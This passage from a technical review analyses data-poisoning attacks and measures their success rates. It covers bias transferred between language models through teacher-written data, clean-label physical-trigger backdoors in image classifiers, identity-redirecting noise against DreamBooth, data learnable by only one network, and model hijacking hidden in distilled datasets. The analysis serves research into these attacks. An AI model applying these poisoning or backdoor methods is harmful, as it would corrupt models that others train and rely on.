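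Draganov and colleagues built the attack by modifying subliminal learning, but conclude that it does not require the teacher and student to start from the same model. The attack also still works after changes that destroy the number-based signal. After another model paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time. They suggest that different models learn similar associations between a target and subtle habits of wording, but they do not establish the cause.

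Later evidence suggests that the filters missed traces of meaning. Conmy (2026) and Casademunt and colleagues (2026), as reported by Feng and colleagues, both attribute the transfer between models to these traces. In the Catholicism data, Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one example in 200. A different filtering model rejected about half of the sampled examples with such words but only 2% of the others. When Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and filtered it with that model, a student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA named Catholicism about half as often. The test used one training run and leaves the remaining half unexplained, but it supports the view that phantom transfer works through content that unrelated models interpret alike.

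The attack needs a lot of such content. In the main experiments, the biased teacher wrote every training example. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Poisoned answers to open-ended requests were much more effective than those to narrow ones, presumably because the teacher had more freedom in what it wrote.

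These experiments show two ways that data can carry a behaviour from one model to another. Subliminal learning relies on the two models sharing parameters and mostly fails when they do not. Phantom transfer relies on associations that many models learn, and FLIP's success across ResNets, and perhaps on the vision transformer, suggests that its labels do too. An attacker who uses trajectory matching in one network's parameter space can therefore still affect a different network, provided the search finds data that relies on associations both networks learn.

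The attacker can also share a starting point with a victim who fine-tunes a public pretrained model, since both can download the same parameters. The first rounds of matching then begin where the victim's training does. But the failures under full fine-tuning show that the outcome still depends on how the victim trains, even when the starting parameters are identical.

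## Perturbed images for fine-tuned classifiers

In March 2026, Dao and colleagues published attacks on image classifiers that start from a public pretrained network. They compared three ways of building poisons on the same tasks, one of which is a form of trajectory matching. Trajectory matching did almost as well as the other two when the victim trained only the last layer of the network, but it mostly failed when the victim fine-tuned the whole network to recognise animals.

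### A real object as the trigger

The victim adapts a pretrained network to a new dataset either by linear probing, which trains a new last layer and leaves everything below it frozen, or by full fine-tuning, in which all the parameters can change. The attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can make faint changes to a few images of the target class, but can't change any labels or interfere with training.

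The trigger is a physical object. In one scenario, an employee wears a particular pair of sunglasses so that a face-recognition system identifies the employee as the chief executive. The poisoned images are slightly altered, correctly labelled photographs of the chief executive, and the sunglasses never appear in them. Nobody has to edit the camera's picture during the attack. But a real object looks different in every photograph, so the victim model has to learn to recognise the object in general, whereas it only has to memorise a fixed pattern when the trigger is digital.

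To build the poisons, the attacker needs photographs of the source class with the trigger. Pasting the trigger in digitally is a poor substitute. An early draft of the paper, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024), compares the two for four pairs of people. With real photographs of people in sunglasses, the attack's success rate was at least 97.8% for every pair. With pasted sunglasses, the rates were 98.0%, 68.6%, 66.3% and 0%.

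### Three things to match

An attacker who could use false labels would add photographs of the employee in sunglasses, labelled as the chief executive. Dao and colleagues treat these mislabelled photographs as the data to distil. They look for perturbations to a few correctly labelled images, so that training on those images produces the same parameters as training on the mislabelled photographs.

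In principle, the attacker could compute how the finished model depends on the perturbations without following the training run at all. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero. A small change to the poisons makes it non-zero, and the parameters must then move to bring it back to zero. The size of that move is

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta} = -H^{-1} G$$

where $\delta$ stands for the perturbations, $H$ is again the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and $G$ describes how the perturbations change the gradient. This requires an exact minimum and the inverse of $H$. For a ResNet-18 with 11.4 million parameters, $H$ has about 130 trillion entries. Dao and colleagues therefore use three cheaper objectives.

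Parameter matching is their version of trajectory matching. The attacker trains a model on the poisoned data and takes its parameters $\theta_t$ at some point. From there, an expert takes $m$ steps on the mislabelled trigger photographs and arrives at $\theta^*_{t+m}$, while the attacker's model takes one step on the poisoned images and arrives at $\theta_{t+1}(\delta)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PM}} = \frac{\|\theta^*_{t+m} - \theta_{t+1}(\delta)\|^2}{\|\theta^*_{t+m} - \theta_t\|^2}$$

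FLIP takes its starting points from a recorded expert run, which the victim's training may never come close to. Here the expert branches off from a run on the poisoned data, so the matching happens at parameters that a victim is more likely to reach.

Gradient matching compares only directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GM}} = 1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{poison}},\, g_{\text{trigger}}\big)$$

Here $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the loss gradient on the poisoned images and $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is the gradient of the attacker's objective on the trigger photographs. (The published formula evaluates the second gradient at $\theta^*$, which the paper defines as the minimum of the trigger loss. The gradient would be zero there, so in practice both gradients presumably come from the same checkpoint.) For the attacker's objective, Dao and colleagues replace the usual cross-entropy loss with the Carlini–Wagner loss,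 which is the source-class score minus the target-class score, limited below by a set floor. They report that this improves gradient matching but worsens parameter matching.

Feature matching ignores gradients with respect to the parameters. It takes the network's internal representation $f(x)$ of each image, just before the last layer, and brings the average for the poisons close to the average for the trigger photographs:

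$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \left\| \operatorname{mean} f(\text{trigger photos}) - \operatorname{mean} f(\text{poisons}) \right\|^2$$

This is the cheapest of the three to compute, because the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through a training step.

### Keeping the attacker's model close to the victim

To strengthen these attacks, Dao and colleagues added three techniques that make the attacker's model a better stand-in for the victim.

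The first is retraining. If an attacker perturbs images against a fixed model, that model has never trained on the perturbations, but the victim will train on them from the start. Dao and colleagues therefore periodically retrain their model on the latest version of the poisoned data and continue with the retrained model.

They also save checkpoints throughout each of these training runs and pick one at random for every update to the perturbations. If they used only the finished model, the poisons might have the wrong effect early in training, when the victim's parameters change most, even if they had the right effect later.

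Finally, they compute the update on an ensemble of several models and average the results. Averaging favors patterns that work on all the models over patterns that depend on one model's random initialization. Dao and colleagues say this makes results vary less between victims with different random seeds and improves transfer.

These techniques deal with outdated models and random variation. The paper's experiments don't vary the batch size or learning rate, so it's unclear how much the techniques help when those differ.

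The evidence that the additions help is strongest for gradient matching. Dao and colleagues compared their version with Sleeper Agent, an earlier attack that uses the same cosine objective. When both attacks used an ensemble of three models and one retraining, the success rate was 62.9% for Sleeper Agent and 74.2% for the new version with a tennis ball as the trigger, and 51.1% and 65.5% with a phone. The two attacks also differed in the loss function, the use of checkpoints and the way they limited the perturbations, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

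### Results on faces and animals

The face dataset contains 12,675 ordinary photographs of 100 people, ten of whom were volunteers who also posed with the triggers. The animal dataset contains 14,081 photographs of 46 species. Its source class is cat, and the attacker wants the model to label a cat as a koala when the picture contains a tennis ball, or as a red panda when it contains a phone. The victim models were a ResNet-50 pretrained on faces and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

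The attacker perturbed 10% of the target class, or 26 to 30 images, which is less than 0.3% of the training set. No pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 255. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points in every case. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, with the standard deviation over three trials for the three matching attacks.

| Trigger | Victim trains | Mislabelled, pasted trigger | Mislabelled, real trigger | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
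|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | last layer | 72.7 | 99.3 | 88.6 ± 5.3 | 95.2 ± 3.3 | 98.2 ± 0.8 |
| Sunglasses | all layers | 17.3 | 99.5 | 65.8 ± 5.5 | 99.1 ± 0.7 | 99.3 ± 0.3 |
| Fake beard | last layer | 85.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.3 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Fake beard | all layers | 59.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Tennis ball | last layer | 72.6 | 89.9 | 93.8 ± 0.9 | 95.1 ± 0.3 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
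| Tennis ball | all layers | 26.6 | 73.0 | 26.9 ± 11.5 | 75.3 ± 4.9 | 59.2 ± 9.5 |
| Phone | last layer | 35.0 | 77.9 | 84.7 ± 2.7 | 87.1 ± 1.8 | 87.7 ± 0.9 |
| Phone | all layers | 1.2 | 56.4 | 2.2 ± 0.7 | 61.5 ± 4.6 | 32.2 ± 12.5 |

When only the last layer was trained, parameter matching reached between 84.7% and 100%. With full fine-tuning on animals, it fell to 26.9% and 2.2%, about the same as mislabelled images with a pasted trigger. Gradient matching still reached 75.3% and 61.5%, and feature matching was between the two.

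Dao and colleagues' attacks consistently beat mislabelled photographs of the real trigger on animals when the victim trains only the last layer. Dao and colleagues state this result without the last-layer condition, but with full fine-tuning only gradient matching scored higher, and its leads of 2.3 and 5.1 points are small for three trials. The matching attacks also used more trigger photographs. Dao and colleagues built the perturbations from half of those available, or roughly 230 per object for the animals, whereas the mislabelling attack added about 30. They measured success on all the trigger photographs, including those used to build the perturbations.

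For gradient matching, the number of poisons mattered more than how strongly the attacker altered them. With the tennis ball and full fine-tuning, raising the share of perturbed koala images from 2.5% to 10% (from about 7 images to 27) increased success from 16.5% to 64.6%. Allowing changes of 16 per pixel instead of 4, with 10% of the images perturbed, added only 9.4 points. The main comparison gives 75.3%, rather than 64.6%, for the same trigger and limits. Some of the settings may have differed, but gaps of around ten points between separate experiments are weak evidence. The gaps between gradient and parameter matching on animals are much larger, at 48 points for the ball and 59 for the phone.

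Each trigger had only one randomly chosen pair of source and target classes, and the choice of pair can matter a lot. In the 2024 draft, gradient matching against a VGG-16 succeeded 100% of the time for two pairs of people and never for another, although the attacker knew the architecture. The draft also reports a test that enlarged the dataset from 100 to 400 people while keeping the number of poisons fixed, and describes the effect as minimal. The attack succeeded more than 84% of the time for three of five pairs, but for the other two its success dropped from 93% to 51.5% and 59.1%.

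### Why full fine-tuning hurts parameter matching

Linear probing nearly satisfies the assumptions of trajectory matching. The attacker and the victim use identical frozen features, and the loss of a linear classifier on those features is convex. If two such classifiers start from different parameters and train on the same data with small enough steps, the distance between their parameters never grows. Errors in the match can still add up, but further training doesn't amplify them.

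It also makes sense that the three objectives perform alike in this setting. Let $p(x)$ be the vector of probabilities that the classifier gives to an image, and $e_t$ the vector with a 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere. With cross-entropy, an image labelled as the target contributes this gradient to the last layer's weights:

$$\big(p(x) - e_t\big)\, f(x)^\top$$

The poisons and the mislabelled trigger photographs both carry the target label. If a perturbation gave a koala photograph exactly the features of a photograph of a cat with a tennis ball, the two photographs would therefore produce the same gradient and, for $m = 1$, the same parameters. The Carlini–Wagner loss changes the first factor of the gradient for the trigger photographs, but the second factor is still their features.

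In full fine-tuning, the features change during training. Dao and colleagues point out that the victim may then diverge far from the attacker's model. The results fit this explanation, but the paper doesn't measure how far the models diverge. Divergence also can't fully explain the loss, since gradient matching faces the same problem and loses much less. Full fine-tuning doesn't always defeat parameter matching either, which still reached 99.8% with the fake beard. Dao and colleagues consider animals harder because a ball or a phone can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size, while a beard is always in the same place on a face. But the two tasks also used different networks with different pretraining, and either could have affected the results.

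The paper argues that gradients are preferable because distances are hard to minimise in a high-dimensional parameter space with many local minima. It reports no test of this, and the argument fits poorly in one respect, because parameter matching as Dao and colleagues define it requires the poisons to reproduce only a short stretch of training, not to reach a distant minimum.

More specifically, parameter matching may set a target step length that faint perturbations can't reach. Suppose $m = 5$, the five expert gradients are identical, and both models use the same learning rate. A poison gradient equal to one of them has a perfect cosine score, but its matching loss is $(1 - 1/5)^2 = 0.64$. When the poison gradient is much too short, the loss is approximately $1 - 2rc$, where $r$ is its relative length and $c$ the cosine. Making the gradient 10% longer then reduces the loss as much as increasing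 the cosine by 10%, so the search may end with a longer gradient that points in a worse direction.

The step length that the objective targets also has little to do with the victim's training. The objective describes a step on poisoned images alone, whereas the victim mixes 27 of them into nearly 12,000 images. With batches of 64, the size used in the 2024 draft, only about one batch in seven would contain any poisoned images, and usually just one. Gradient matching also assumes a step that the victim never takes, but it does not constrain the step's length.

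A longer gradient can help an attacker because it gives a poison more influence on the batch it appears in. Running parameter matching with $m = 1$ and then with larger values would show how much requiring long steps hurts the attack. Even at $m = 1$, a fair comparison with gradient matching would need the same loss function for the trigger photographs, because the published versions also differ in that loss.

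Dao and colleagues also argue that their attacks succeed by teaching the victim general features of the trigger, while mislabelled photographs only lead it to memorise examples. They point to enlarged perturbations, which show the outlines of sunglasses and beards, and several ball-like shapes on a koala. The poisons evidently contain a faint version of the trigger, but if the victim needed nothing else, the same poisons should work on any network that can recognise a tennis ball.

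### Transfer to other architectures

Dao and colleagues built poisons for four architectures and tested each set on all four. They used only gradient matching, with the tennis ball as the trigger, perturbed 20% of the koala images, and fine-tuned the full model. MobileNetV2 is a compact network designed for phones, and DeiT-tiny is a small vision transformer. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

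| Victim | Poisons made for ResNet-18 | Made for MobileNetV2 | Made for VGG-11 | Made for DeiT-tiny | Made for an ensemble of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 87.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.4 | 86.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 88.5 |
| VGG-11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| DeiT-tiny | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 21.5 | 37.2 |

Poisons made for one architecture worked on another at most 2.4% of the time. Jha and colleagues moved FLIP's labels between two ResNets with little loss, but the difference is partly due to which networks the researchers chose. Dao and colleagues picked four clearly different designs, so their test doesn't show how well the poisons would work on a closely related network such as a ResNet-34.

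The ensemble was tested only on architectures it contains, so the results in the ensemble column don't show that the poisons would work on a new one. Dao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ensemble finds universal trigger features that generalise well across architectures. The results are still useful to an attacker with four candidates for the victim's network, who can cover them all at once. Leaving one architecture out of the ensemble and using it as the victim would be a simple test of whether the poisons work on an architecture outside the ensemble.

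Poisons made with the ensemble did better on each of the four networks than poisons made for that network alone, by 2 to 16 points. This is some indirect evidence for shared features, because if the search had only overlaid four unrelated patterns within the same small pixel budget, the ensemble should have done worse on each network. Averaging over more models could also explain part of the gain.

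The 2024 draft tested transfer on faces, where results varied much more. It used three architectures and two pairs of people, with sunglasses as the trigger. Each cell gives gradient matching's success rate in per cent, first for people 1 and 7, then for people 3 and 6.

| Poisons made for | Inception-ResNet victim | ResNet-50 victim | VGG-16 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet | 96.9 / 100 | 46.4 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 99.5 |
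| ResNet-50 | 1.7 / 72.9 | 99.7 / 100 | 35.3 / 98.6 |
| VGG-16 | 3.7 / 72.9 | 91.5 / 71.5 | 100 / 100 |

Feature matching did worse than gradient matching in all twelve mismatched cases. The high figures for people 3 and 6 are less impressive than they look, because person 6, apparently the target, wears black glasses in most of the training photographs. In another experiment with person 6 as the target, a ResNet-50 trained without poisoned data mistook a different volunteer in sunglasses for person 6 26% of the time. Against VGG-16, adding photographs of the target in sunglasses worked 98.6% of the time for people 3 and 6, as often as the poisons made for a ResNet-50.

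The 91.5% for people 1 and 7, from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, is better evidence that perturbations can transfer between architectures, though the figure in the opposite direction was only 35.3%. Sunglasses always cover the same part of a face, and all the networks were pretrained on the same large face dataset, which may have given them similar features for the perturbations to exploit.

Neither the draft nor the conference paper reports whether parameter matching transfers to other architectures. It had already failed on animals with full fine-tuning on the architecture it was built for. A test on faces would be more informative, because parameter matching worked there with the fake beard and gradient matching sometimes transferred.

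## Image owners who use the method to protect their pictures

People can poison photographs of themselves before posting them, so that anyone who fine-tunes an image generator on the pictures gets a model that draws someone else. In March 2026, Lee and colleagues published TAFAP (Trajectory Alignment via Fine-tuning with Adversarial Perturbations), which does this with trajectory matching. The owner of the photographs is the poisoner, and the victim is anyone who trains on them without permission.

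Most protections of this kind only try to ruin the generator's output. Lee and colleagues want to make the generator draw a chosen face when asked for the owner, partly because this would be evidence that someone trained it on the owner's pictures. The chosen faces in their experiments belonged to other people in two public photo collections. If an owner did the same, the fakes would show another real person, so an invented face would be a better target.

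### DreamBooth and LoRA

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, the network receives a real picture with noise added, together with a caption, and learns to predict the noise. DreamBooth trains such a model to generate a new person by continuing this training on a few photographs of them with a caption like "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare string used to stand for that person. A second loss term, computed on generated pictures of other people, preserves the model's ability to generate other people.

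Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheaper. It freezes every weight matrix $W$ of the original model and learns a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

At rank $r$, LoRA's matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and its matrix $A$ has $r$ rows. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, training at rank 4 therefore adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023) report in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* that LoRA with DreamBooth has a share of more than 90% on an open-source customisation platform, so that combination is a sensible guess for what a victim will use.

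The main benefit for trajectory matching is reduced storage. A rank-4 checkpoint takes about 3 MB, or 6 MB with the optimiser's state. TAFAP uses about 600 checkpoints from each of three expert runs, which take between 5 and 11 GB in total. The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 860 million parameters, so 1,800 full copies would take about 6 TB.

With LoRA, the owner and the victim also share most of their parameters, since both download the same $W$ and neither changes it. $B$ normally starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so all runs begin with the same generator but different values in $A$.

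### How TAFAP chooses the noise

The owner fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 12 photographs of the target person and saves a checkpoint after every step. Three of these runs serve as experts. The owner then optimizes the noise added to 12 photographs of themselves over 2,000 rounds. In each round, they load a random expert checkpoint, take eight fine-tuning steps on their own photographs with the current noise, and compute the matching loss against the checkpoint that the expert reached eight steps later. They then change each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. No pixel can differ from its original value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels out of 255.

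In the main tests, the victim fine-tunes for 1,000 steps on the altered photographs, with the generator, LoRA rank, caption and learning rate that the owner expected. The experts' checkpoints cover only the first 600 steps. Lee and colleagues write that all their experiments use random seed 0. If the seed also fixed the starting values of $A$, the victim may have started from the same values as an expert, which would not happen in practice. Testing victims with other seeds would show whether this affects the results.

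### Results against older methods

Lee and colleagues compared TAFAP with three earlier methods that also pull the generator toward a target. The similarity scores in the table, computed with a face-recognition network, measure how closely generated faces match photographs of the owner and of the target. A score of 1 would mean identical features. BRISQUE measures general image quality, and lower scores are better.

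| Protection | Similarity to owner | Similarity to target | BRISQUE | Images without a detectable face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.042 | 1.40 | 0% |
| T-ASPL | 0.226 | 0.147 | 23.69 | 13.4% |
| Mist | 0.368 | 0.108 | 26.70 | 1.4% |
| ACE | 0.405 | 0.177 | 32.74 | 1.9% |
| TAFAP | 0.202 | 0.393 | 11.51 | 0% |

A generator trained on unprotected photographs scores 0.536 for similarity to the person in them, so a score of 0.393 indicates a fairly strong likeness to the target. T-ASPL hides the owner almost as well as TAFAP does, but mainly by distorting the face. Lee and colleagues sampled the pairs of people at random and report neither the number of pairs nor error margins. These omissions may not matter much for similarity to the target, where the gap is large, but the difference between 0.202 and 0.226 means little.

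In some cases, the generator produced a blend of the two people. Lee and colleagues see this as a possible way to control the degree of change, and show a face shifting gradually toward the target as the number of noise updates increases. A blend is a partial failure for an owner who wants to be unrecognisable, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often it occurs.

### Matching a path or matching single states

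Lee and colleagues attribute their result to controlling the whole training trajectory. They call the older methods "snapshot" methods because each computes its noise from one state of the model at a time.

This description fits *Mist* (2023), which uses only the original pretrained model and makes the encoded photograph resemble an encoded target. It is less accurate for T-ASPL, from *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023), and ACE, from Zheng and colleagues. Both alternate between fine-tuning a stand-in model and updating the noise, so the noise has to work on a series of partly trained models. TAFAP never follows a whole run. Each round covers eight steps from a random checkpoint, and the objective doesn't correct for a victim model that has diverged from the expert's trajectory.

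A more important difference may be that T-ASPL and ACE push the current model's denoising prediction for an altered photograph toward a target, while TAFAP is based on how training on the photograph would change the model's parameters. That difference would remain even if a method like TAFAP used only one training step. Lee and colleagues say that eight steps gave the best balance between alignment and computation, but publish no results for other numbers of steps. Running TAFAP with one step, and then with many steps from one fixed checkpoint, would separate the benefit of a longer path from the benefit of comparing parameters.

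Matching longer stretches of training may help. Distilled images usually got better when Cazenavette and colleagues matched more steps. DreamBooth's training is also very noisy here, because each step uses one photograph and random noise, and matching over eight steps averages out some of this noise. But averaging eight separate gradients at one checkpoint might reduce the noise equally well.

The comparison also puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Mist and ACE normally aim for a chaotic pattern that makes the output unusable, but Lee and colleagues replaced the pattern with a face and kept only the part of each loss that pulls toward the target. When Zheng and colleagues had earlier tried a face as ACE's target, the generator added texture to its pictures instead of drawing that face.

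T-ASPL performed quite differently in the original tests by Le and colleagues, where it lowered similarity to the owner only from 0.63 to 0.57, while the untargeted version, ASPL, lowered it to 0.33. Their tests used a newer generator, full fine-tuning and four photographs per person, and their released code combines the pull toward the target with an untargeted term. The T-ASPL in the table above is therefore a substantially changed method.

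TAFAP clearly redirects identity better than these adapted versions. The experiments don't establish that following a path is the reason.

### Other generators and unprotected photographs

Lee and colleagues tried their altered photographs on two victims that fine-tuned without LoRA, one with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one with version 2.1. They show the results in a single figure of sample pictures and give no scores. The faces no longer looked much like the owner, but some looked more like the target than others. Lee and colleagues expected the photographs to transfer well because Cazenavette and colleagues had reported good transfer for distilled images, although those images did much worse on networks other than the one used to make them.

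In tests, protections that only spoil the output have worked across versions of Stable Diffusion. Le and colleagues made ASPL noise with version 1.4 and tested it on version 2.1. Similarity to the owner was 0.31, about the same as the 0.33 they got when they used version 2.1 for both. ACE also degraded pictures across versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. These results don't carry over to TAFAP's aim, because far fewer disturbances will turn a face into a particular other face than will ruin it.

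A victim may also have photographs that the owner never altered. Le and colleagues tested this with ASPL by giving the victim four photographs and varying how many were clean. Similarity to the owner rose from 0.33 with no clean photographs to 0.43 with one, 0.53 with two, and 0.61 with three, close to the 0.63 for no protection. In TAFAP's tests, every photograph has the noise, which is unrealistic for anyone who already has pictures online.

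### Compressed and cleaned photographs

Websites compress and resize pictures, and a victim can also do this on purpose. The table shows how well TAFAP worked when Lee and colleagues processed the protected photographs before fine-tuning.

| Processing | Similarity to owner | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0.393 |
| Slight blur (kernel 3) | 0.207 | 0.353 |
| Medium blur (kernel 5) | 0.324 | 0.246 |
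| Stronger blur (kernel 7) | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.297 | 0.246 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.372 | 0.186 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.426 | 0.171 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 0.374 | 0.105 |
| Enlarged to double size and restored | 0.389 | 0.304 |
| Shrunk to half size and restored | 0.496 | 0.228 |
| Unprotected photographs | 0.536 | 0.042 |

Shrinking a protected photograph and enlarging it again takes a second, and it brought the likeness to the owner almost back to its unprotected level. JPEG compression at quality 70 was milder but still removed more than a third of the similarity to the target. Lee and colleagues conclude that the protection stays effective even under aggressive processing, since the protected photographs beat the unprotected ones on both scores in every row. However, protection can meet that standard after losing most of its effect.

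The comparison with unprocessed photographs also overstates TAFAP's protection, because blur and compression damage a face by themselves. This probably explains why the owner was harder to recognise at JPEG quality 10 than at 30, even though the model was steered less strongly toward the target. Fine-tuning on unprotected photographs with the same processing would give a fairer baseline.

TAFAP seems to withstand compression better than ASPL. JPEG compression at quality 70 undid about half of ASPL's effect on similarity to the owner in tests by Le and colleagues, and a little over a quarter of TAFAP's effect in a separate experiment. The two experiments used different generators and image sizes, so the comparison is rough.

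Nobody seems to have tested TAFAP against purification, in which a generative model redraws a photograph to remove the noise. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested it on six other protections, including Mist, using a diffusion model of a different design from the one the owner prepared for. Purifying the pictures before editing them reduced the distance between the results and edits of the clean originals by 50% to 70% on a standard measure. Purification could be more effective against TAFAP than against protections that spoil the output. If a purifier removes the noise but also damages the photograph, an owner who wanted a recognisable target face does not get one, but an owner who only wanted unusable fakes still gets them, which Zheng and colleagues count as a success for ACE.

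### Data that teaches only one network

*Ungeneralizable Examples* (Ye and Wang, 2024) describes an earlier method that makes deliberate use of poor transfer between networks. It alters a dataset so that one authorised network can learn from it and others can't. The data owner fixes that network's architecture and initial parameters in advance. A research group could then publish its data for a partner without letting everyone else train on it.

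The owner trains the authorised network on the original images and saves checkpoints. A second network then learns to add faint noise to each image using three losses. The first is a cosine gradient-matching loss, averaged over the checkpoints, which compares the gradients from an original image and its altered version under the same label. On its own, this loss is lowest when the images don't change. The harm comes from the second loss, which uses the pretrained vision model CLIP to push each altered image's features away from the original's and toward a description of a wrong class. The third loss makes it harder for another network to learn by copying the authorised network's outputs.

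The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The authorised network is a ResNet-18.

| Training images | Authorised network | ResNet-18, other initial parameters | Plain CNN | ResNetC-20 | ResNetC-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.05 | 95.05 | 86.57 | 92.28 | 93.04 |
| CLIP feature loss only | 22.59 | 22.44 | 18.36 | 20.37 | 22.39 |
| Gradient matching and feature loss | 94.34 | 45.95 | 46.97 | 56.97 | 75.07 |
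| All three losses | 93.89 | 26.12 | 26.46 | 30.63 | 36.08 |

The feature loss makes the images nearly useless to every network, including the authorised one. Adding gradient matching restores almost all of the authorised network's performance but only part of the others'. The damaging noise therefore transfers well between networks, but the correction transfers poorly.

With all three losses, a ResNet-18 with different initial parameters did no better than a plain CNN. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where the authorised network reached 74.68% (78.24% with the original images) and a ResNet-18 with different initial parameters reached 16.55%. FLIP's flipped labels, by contrast, worked on victims with any random initial parameters. Pixel changes across a whole dataset can evidently be much more specific to one training run than label changes.

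The protection weakens when the owner authorises more networks. With one authorised ResNet-18, an outsider's plain CNN reached 26.46% accuracy. With two that had different initial parameters, it reached 43.28%, and with three, 72.42%. Accuracy on the authorised networks fell to about 90%. One explanation is that image changes that work for several training runs also work for unplanned ones, as poisoners hope when they use many experts. Another is that each extra network to match leaves less room for harmful noise. Reporting how far the feature loss fell in each case would help distinguish these explanations.

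Ye and Wang assume that outsiders can obtain the authorised network, and their third loss makes it harder to train another network on its outputs. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 87.10% accuracy without the loss and 35.23% with it. But an outsider who has the initial parameters can train the authorised network themselves, so the owner would have to keep those parameters secret. Ye and Wang didn't test whether compressing or purifying the images makes them usable again.

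The idea has had few successors. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) cites Ungeneralizable Examples and TAFAP together under "controlled learnability", which it still describes as a direction for future work. It lists two other methods with them, both based on reversible changes to the images. An authorised user can undo these changes and train any model they like, so the methods don't have to match a particular network.

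## Synthetic datasets that carry a hidden task

In FLIP and the attacks by Dao and colleagues, a large majority of the training examples are clean, which dilutes the effect of the poisons. An attacker who publishes a distilled dataset can avoid this dilution, because the victim may download a few hundred synthetic images and train on nothing else. *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a dataset to hide a whole second task in the victim's model, and trajectory matching is one step of the method.

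### Model hijacking

Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the idea of making someone else's model perform a second, hidden task. For example, if the victim trains a classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the attacker privately pairs each class with a digit, such as "airplane" with 0 and "cat" with 3. If the attack works, the attacker can send the model a picture containing a handwritten 3, get the label "cat", and read it as 3. The model still classifies ordinary photographs as usual. A backdoor is a special case in which the hidden task has only one label. The hidden task can't have more classes than the original one, and the attacker must be able to query the finished model.

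Salem and colleagues give two motives for the attack. The attacker saves the cost of hosting a model, which they put at $0.11 to $2.44 an hour on Google's service in Europe. The attacker can also make the model's owner responsible for something illegal or unethical, such as a classifier that secretly recognises faces in pornographic films. The second motive is more convincing, because the saving seems small for the work involved.

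Salem and colleagues trained a network to redraw handwritten digits to look like the owner's data, because an owner would notice digits in a set of animal photographs. The attacker later passes queries through the same network. A CIFAR-10 classifier recognized the hidden digits with more than 99% accuracy and lost less than one point on its original task. Harder hidden tasks worked less well, with accuracy of 58.6% for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs.

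### Disguise, compression and matching

Shi and colleagues adapt this disguise and then shrink the result to a distilled dataset. Their disguising network, the Transporter, takes an image $x_o$ from the original task and an image $x_h$ from the hidden task and produces a blend $x_c$. It learns to minimise

$$\lambda_v \|x_c - x_o\| + \lambda_s \|F(x_c) - F(x_h)\|$$

where $F$ gives the internal features of a pretrained network. The first term makes the blend look like the original image to a person, and the second makes it resemble the hidden-task image to a network. An airplane blended with a 0 can carry the label "airplane", which is correct for both tasks.

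To compress the blends, the attacker cuts each one into patches and keeps the patch that a pretrained classifier recognises best. The attacker then combines four patches from the same class into one synthetic image and gives it a soft label. Four patches per image worked best in tests. A single patch held too little information, and 25 patches left only fragments.

The trajectory loss is meant to protect the faint features of the hidden task, which compression could easily destroy. The expert is a model trained on the full set of blends, so it can already do both tasks. The student trains on the compressed images, and the attacker reduces the usual matching loss between the two models. The paper doesn't make clear whether this step changes the pixels, the soft labels or both. FLIP uses matching to find the poison, but here the Transporter has already made it, so matching is only needed to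 preserve it.

### Success on both tasks

The experiments used various pairs of datasets from MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and 200 classes of ImageNet. The victims fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 or VGG-16 on only the synthetic images, with 50 per class.

Accuracy on the hidden task was above 96% in every pair when that task had ten classes, and above 64% when it had a hundred. Accuracy on the original task stayed within 1.52 points of a model trained on a clean distilled dataset of the same size. With 25 images per class, accuracy on the ten-class hidden tasks was still above 84%, but accuracy on the original task also fell.

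The clean distilled dataset is a low baseline for judging the poisoned one. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 set scored 67.8% on the original task, while Jha and colleagues got 94.1% from a ResNet-18 trained on all the real images. Most of the victim's lost accuracy comes from using distilled data rather than from the poisoning.

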